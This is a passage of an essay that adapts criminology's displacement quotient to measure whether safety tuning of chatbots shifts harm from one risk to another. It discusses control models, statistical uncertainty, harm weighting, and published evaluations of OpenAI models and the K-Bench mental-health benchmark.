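| 0 | No side effect | None |
| Between 0 and −1 | Displacement cancels part of the gain | Partial |
| About −1 | Displacement cancels the whole gain | Strict |
| Below −1 | Displacement exceeds the gain | Expanding |

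A guide for American police, the COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, applies the formula to a project in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 nearby, while the control area went from 308 to 318. Had the first two areas followed the control, they would have ended with about 214 and 184 crimes. The project therefore prevented about 104 crimes in the target area and 27 nearby, or 131 in total, and the quotient is 27/104, or 0.26. (The guide prints 0.41, which does not follow from its own figures.)

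In *The geographical movement of a crime* (2003), Bowers and Johnson report that where a series of British burglary prevention schemes reduced burglary, the benefits were more likely to spread than the burglary was to move. The later reviews of policing found broadly the same.

### Adapting the quotient to a chatbot

For a chatbot, the target area becomes a test of the target risk, the surrounding area becomes a test of a non-target risk, and the control is a copy of the same model that developers have trained on neutral material. Suppose each test has 100 prompts. Safety tuning cuts harmful answers on the target test from 40 to 20, but harmful answers on the non-target test rise from 10 to 14. The control copy gives 50 harmful answers on the two tests together, both before and after its own training. Then

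*Q* = (14/50 − 10/50) / (20/50 − 40/50) = 0.08 / −0.40 = −0.2.

A fifth of the gain is lost, but harmful answers still fall by 16 overall. When the control is steady, as here, the quotient is −*y*/*x*.

The same sum gives a rough test of the fourth condition when applied to results from three studies of model training and internals. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a Llama model on English refusals and also tested it in Slovenian. Qian and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved Qwen2-7B on privacy but made it worse on fairness. Mahmoud and colleagues pushed Llama-3-8B's internal activity away from false statements, which made it answer harmful requests more often.

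| Intervention | Harm that fell | Other harm | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| English refusal training | English harmful answers, 81.1% to 0.05% | Slovenian harmful answers, 73.3% to 19.8% | +0.66 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B | Privacy failures, 26% to 21% | Fairness failures, 33% to 46% | −2.6 |
| Weak push towards truth | Wrong answers, 85.6% to 84.4% | Harmful requests answered, 0.8% to 2.2% | −1.2 |
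| Strong push towards truth | Wrong answers, 85.6% to 73.9% | Harmful requests answered, 0.8% to 74.8% | −6.3 |

These quotients were calculated without a control copy, and all but the first row weight two quite different failures equally. There are also too few cases to show what is typical. But if models conserved harm, the quotient would stay near −1, and it ranges from clearly positive to far below −1. Within a single intervention, it changes from −1.2 to −6.3 as the intervention gets stronger. The negative rows are still bad news for developers, because a loss several times larger than the gain is worse than the strict balloon effect.

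### What makes a sound control

The COPS Office advises police to choose a control area that resembles the target area and that neither the response nor any other scheme could have affected. A model from before safety tuning meets the second condition but not quite the first, because it has had less training than the tuned model, and extra training of any kind can change how a model behaves.

A better control is a copy of the same base model, given the same amount of training by the same method on examples of similar length that are unrelated to either risk. Any remaining difference between the two copies should come from the content of the safety examples. Meng and colleagues made such a comparison possible by training a copy of Gemma on maths. Without it, an evaluator would have attributed the whole rise in misuse to the fairness defence, when more than a third of it might have happened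 with any training.

Criminologists have to use one area's trend to predict another's, but doing the same with chatbots can be misleading. In the next example, the control copy's total stays at 50, so the formula still gives −0.2.

| Harmful answers | Starting model | After safety tuning | After neutral training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target test | 40 | 20 | 36 |
| Non-target test | 10 | 14 | 14 |
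| Total | 50 | 34 | 50 |

Yet the non-target risk rose just as much in the copy that had no safety tuning, so tuning against the target risk displaced nothing. The developer can avoid the mistake by comparing each risk with the same risk in the control copy:

*Q* = (*N*control − *N*tuned) / (*T*control − *T*tuned) = (14 − 14) / (36 − 20) = 0.

The starting scores drop out because both copies began as the same model. No police force has two districts that alike.

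The choice of neutral material for training the control copy also matters. Maths problems contain few dangerous requests, but a set of helpful chats could teach a model to comply with any request. That would make the control copy more harmful and the safety tuning look better than it was. Comparing results from two kinds of neutral material would reveal the problem. Repeating each training run a few times would also help, because two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models.

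When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, the comparison with the starting model matters more than the comparison with the control, because users will be exposed to the kinds of harmful answers the non-target test found, all 14 of them, whatever caused them. The control is more useful for choosing a remedy. If any training would have caused the rise, the developer can try a gentler training method. If the safety examples caused it, the developer needs different examples or some way to protect what the two risks share.

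The result also depends on which non-target risks are measured. The COPS Office calls for a logical reason to expect displacement to a particular place or type of crime, and warns that displaced crimes can go unnoticed if the surrounding area being measured is very large. Similarly, an average over dozens of chatbot harms can hide a rise in one of them.

### When the quotient misleads

In the winter of 2004–05, police in Camden, New Jersey, put extra uniformed patrols on a group of troubled streets for seven weeks. Ratcliffe and Breen compared those weeks with the seven before. Violent crime rose by 7.7% on the patrolled streets and 6.6% in the rest of the city, but fell by 53.8% in the surrounding area. The quotient was −108.5, which, according to the guide, means that displacement was more than 100 times as large as the direct effect, even though violent crime near the patrols had more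 than halved.

The patrolled streets had done almost exactly as badly as the rest of the city, so the denominator was only 0.001, which made the result enormous. The denominator was also positive, so an improvement nearby looked like displacement.

For vehicle crime, the result was misleading in the opposite direction. These crimes fell by 5.3% on the patrolled streets and 2.4% nearby, but by 43.6% in the rest of the city, which was the control. The patrolled and nearby areas both did worse than the control, so dividing one shortfall by the other gave a positive number, +2.3, which looks like a large spread of benefits.

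Ratcliffe and Breen report that Bowers and Johnson advise against looking for displacement when the target has not improved. The quotient therefore cannot be used for the Llama model that Razin and colleagues tuned to refuse unsafe requests, because its refusal rate on those requests fell.

Even when tuning works, the quotient can be very uncertain. In the worked example, harmful answers on the non-target test rose from 10 to 14 out of 100. If the prompts are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 13. The true quotient could be slightly positive, or the rise in harm on the non-target test could have cancelled more than half of tuning's gain. Detecting a rise from 10% to 14% four times out of five would take about 1,000 prompts for each version of the model. Using the same prompts for both versions would reduce that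 number somewhat.

### Severity and frequency

So far every harmful answer has counted the same, which is hard to defend if one test covers crude jokes and the other covers missed signs of suicide risk. Wheeler (2020) explains how to add severity to a related displacement test in *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*. The analyst estimates the change in each type of crime, multiplies it by a weight for severity and adds up the results. The analyst must also multiply the variance of each change, a measure of its uncertainty, by the square of the weight.

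In the chatbot example, suppose each harmful answer on the target test counts as 1 and each one on the non-target test counts as *w*. Tuning then reduces weighted harm by 20 − 4*w*.

| Weight of non-target harm (*w*) | Net reduction in harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 to 31 |
| 3 | 8 | −22 to 38 |
| 5 | 0 | −47 to 47 |
| 10 | −20 | −111 to 71 |

A partial displacement becomes a strict balloon effect if the non-target harm is five times as bad as the target harm, and an expanding balloon effect if it is worse than that. The test can establish less as the weight on the non-target harm increases, because the weight multiplies the uncertainty in a small count as well as the count itself.

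Wheeler would leave out any crime with fewer than five cases in one of the areas or periods, even murder, because giving a crime a large weight does not make up for having few cases. Developers have an advantage over police because they can generate more cases to study. If a model gives a usable poison recipe twice in 1,000 attempts, its developer can run 100,000 attempts.

The weights are a matter of judgement. For crime, Wheeler mentions basing them on sentencing data, police estimates of what crimes cost, and surveys of how serious the public thinks crimes are. There is no sentencing data for a chatbot's stereotyped remarks, so surveys and expert estimates are the likelier sources. Reasonable people will disagree about the weights, which is a good reason to publish the separate scores alongside any total.

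How often people send each kind of prompt can matter even more than severity. Suppose that out of a million conversations, 100 contain a target request and 10,000 contain a non-target one. If tuning lowers the failure rate on target requests by 20 percentage points and raises it on non-target requests by 4, it prevents 20 harmful answers and causes 400. Weighting the same test scores by frequency changes the quotient from −0.2 to −20. If the two frequencies were reversed, tuning would prevent 2,000 harmful answers and cause 4. A developer can estimate these frequencies from chat logs, but an outside evaluator usually can't.

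Laboratory tests also leave out users who switch to other services. If 30% of the harm prevented on the target test reappeared on those services, 6 of the 20 prevented harmful answers would be offset. Subtracting those 6 and the 4 extra harmful answers on the non-target test leaves a net reduction of 10, half the reduction measured on the target test alone.

### Percentages and repeated tests

Suppose tuning cuts the target risk from 40% to 20% but raises another risk from 1% to 2%. A table of relative changes would show −50% and +100%, which makes the side effect look twice as large as the benefit. In absolute terms, the target risk fell by 20 percentage points and the other rose by one. On two tests of 1,000 prompts each, tuning has removed 200 harmful answers and added 10. Dividing the change in the other risk by the change in the target risk gives −0.05.

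Wheeler makes the same point about policing. Cutting 100 crimes by 20% prevents 20, while cutting 30 crimes by 50% prevents only 15. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) combine a relative change rate with significance tests in *From Defender to Devil*, another version of their cross-risk study. Relative changes have no units, so a toxicity grade and a leak rate can go in one table. They also draw attention to a rare but terrible harm that has doubled. But they can't be added up to show whether total harm fell, so a reader needs the starting rates as well.

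Checking many risks can also produce false alarms. A developer who targets one of nine risk scores has eight others to test. If tuning has no side effects and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, assuming the tests are independent. *From Defender to Devil* covers 14 models with defences. Eight tests on each would make 112, and about six would be significant by chance if the defences had no side effects.

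The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.6% for eight tests. This makes real increases harder to detect, so finding the rise from 10% to 14% would take about 1,700 prompts per version instead of 1,000. A strict threshold also helps a developer who would rather not find an increase, because "no significant increase" may only mean that the test was too small. Confidence intervals are more informative because they show how large an increase the test could have missed.

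Wheeler prefers to pool the weighted changes into a single test. This measures the change in total harm directly and avoids repeated testing, but it does not show which risk got worse. A developer needs the pooled result to decide whether tuning helped and separate results for each risk to decide what to fix.

### Three OpenAI models in difficult conversations

Which of two real models looks safer can depend on the choice of weights. After users protested that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy, Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. The scenarios included a person with suicidal thoughts, a lonely retiree and a user who tries to extract medical advice by guilt-tripping the chatbot. Each scenario had ten fixed user messages. Running every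 scenario five times on each model produced 210 conversations and 2,100 responses.

An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, where higher is safer or better. The composite is a weighted average. The last column gives the probability of differences at least this large if the three models were really alike.

| Dimension (weight) | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p* |
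|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detection (30%) | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety (20%) | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | <0.001 |
| Empathy (15%) | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability (15%) | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency (10%) | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Boundary safety (10%) | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Composite | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

Empathy hardly differed between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing that someone was in danger but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. If the 5% significance threshold is divided among the seven tests, the differences in crisis detection and advice safety remain significant, but the difference in reliability does not.

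In raw points, the loss on advice safety (0.42) is 53% of the gain on crisis detection (0.79). With the study's weights, the loss is 35% of the gain. Anyone who saw only the composite score would conclude that little had changed.

Keeman and Keeman give crisis detection the largest weight because they consider a missed crisis the most serious error. This weighting is sensible, but it also determines the ranking. The next table shows the composites recalculated from the published averages, with only the weights of crisis detection and advice safety changed.

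| Crisis detection weight | Advice safety weight | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 8.94 | 9.10 | 9.19 |
| 30% (as published) | 20% (as published) | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 9.20 | 9.19 | 9.20 |
| 10% | 40% | 9.33 | 9.23 | 9.21 |

Swapping the two weights makes GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini tie at 9.20, and weights of 10% and 40% put GPT-4o ahead. The differences are small and may not be statistically significant under any of these weights. But by choosing the weights, a developer could use the same scores to show that the newer model was safer or that it was not.

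Averages also hide very bad replies. In a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection averaged 6.76 over the conversation but only 3.6 in its second and third replies. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini averaged 7.64 for advice safety and GPT-4o 9.68. GPT-4o's crisis detection also varied much more between conversations, with a standard deviation of 2.26 against 1.03 for GPT-5-mini. If most of the harm comes from a few very bad replies, a difference of 0.79 in the average may understate the change. In that case, counting replies that score below some danger level would measure net harm better than averaging the scores.

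The study is weak evidence about safety tuning because OpenAI changed many other things between the models, and there is no control model that differs only in its safety training. GPT-5-mini is a small version of GPT-5, so its size may explain some of the differences. o4-mini is built for step-by-step reasoning and was included only because of a configuration error. The five runs of each scenario also used the same script, so the 70 conversations per model provide less evidence than 70 different ones would.

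The scores come from a platform owned by Michael Keeman's company, and nobody had yet checked them against human clinicians. But Keeman and Keeman had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy and reported that it did not. The study is most useful for showing that a composite score can stay nearly the same while two of its parts move in opposite directions.

### Whether separate risks move together

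A trade-off between two scores would matter more if models that handle one danger well generally handled others badly. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison of 125 configurations of 33 models from 14 providers, where a configuration is a model with a particular prompt and reasoning setting. Each configuration had conversations with 200 simulated patients, 160 of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, substance misuse, domestic violence or some combination. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

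| Risk | Average | Lowest | Highest | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 89.3 | 44.7 | 96.4 | GPT-5.2 |
| Self-harm | 92.3 | 48.4 | 98.8 | GPT-5.2 |
| Substance misuse | 89.4 | 51.9 | 97.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| Domestic violence | 88.9 | 51.1 | 96.9 | Claude Fable 5 |

These scores show little sign of a trade-off. IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Micro had the lowest overall score for risk handling, 52.4 with the basic prompt, and probably had the lowest score in each of the four rows.

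No other model scored below 81 on that measure, so the weakest model was weak on every measure. The top models differ from row to row, but several of their scores are so close that their order may be due to chance.

Vowels and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.883 between the overall score and the combined score for handling risk. The overall score includes the combined risk score, so the two would correlate to some extent anyway. This makes the result weaker evidence that different kinds of safety are correlated than it seems.

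The newer OpenAI models in K-Bench score higher than an older one, both for risk handling and overall. With the same basic prompt and no extra reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 85.3 for risk handling and 95.7 overall, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.1 and 98.1. This doesn't contradict Keeman and Keeman, because K-Bench doesn't score unsafe advice separately, and a good overall average could hide worse performance on it. K-Bench's averages also hide wide variation in the skills it does score. Nearly every configuration recognised risk well, with an average of 99.8, but scores for asking the right follow-up questions averaged 79.9 and went as low as 22.1.

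Comparisons between models can't rule out displacement within a single model. A more capable model may do better on every risk even if its safety tuning moved some harm from one risk to another. Handling any of the four K-Bench risks also takes much the same skill, noticing that someone is in danger and asking about it, so scores on them are more likely to improve together than scores on, for example, privacy and stereotyping.

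K-Bench includes 61 comparisons within a model, but they test a change of instructions, not training. A prompt that told the model to be a warm, supportive listener improved risk handling in 24 of them and worsened it in 37. The average change was only +0.11 points, but that can't be assumed for a particular model, because individual results ranged from a loss of 6.1 for one version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super to a gain of 17.9 for Granite.

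The scoring is better validated than Keeman and Keeman's. The automated judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items compared, though agreement on the severity of risk was lower, at 82.5%. GPT-4o played both the patients and the judge. A company that employs one of the lead researchers helped fund the work.

A proper test of displacement could use the same 200 patients. A developer would submit three models: a starting model, a copy tuned only to handle suicide risk better, and a copy given an equal amount of training on neutral material. Testing all three would take 600 conversations. Comparing the two trained copies on self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence would give a quotient for each of these harms. Vowels and colleagues keep the test conversations private, so the developer could not have trained the models on them.
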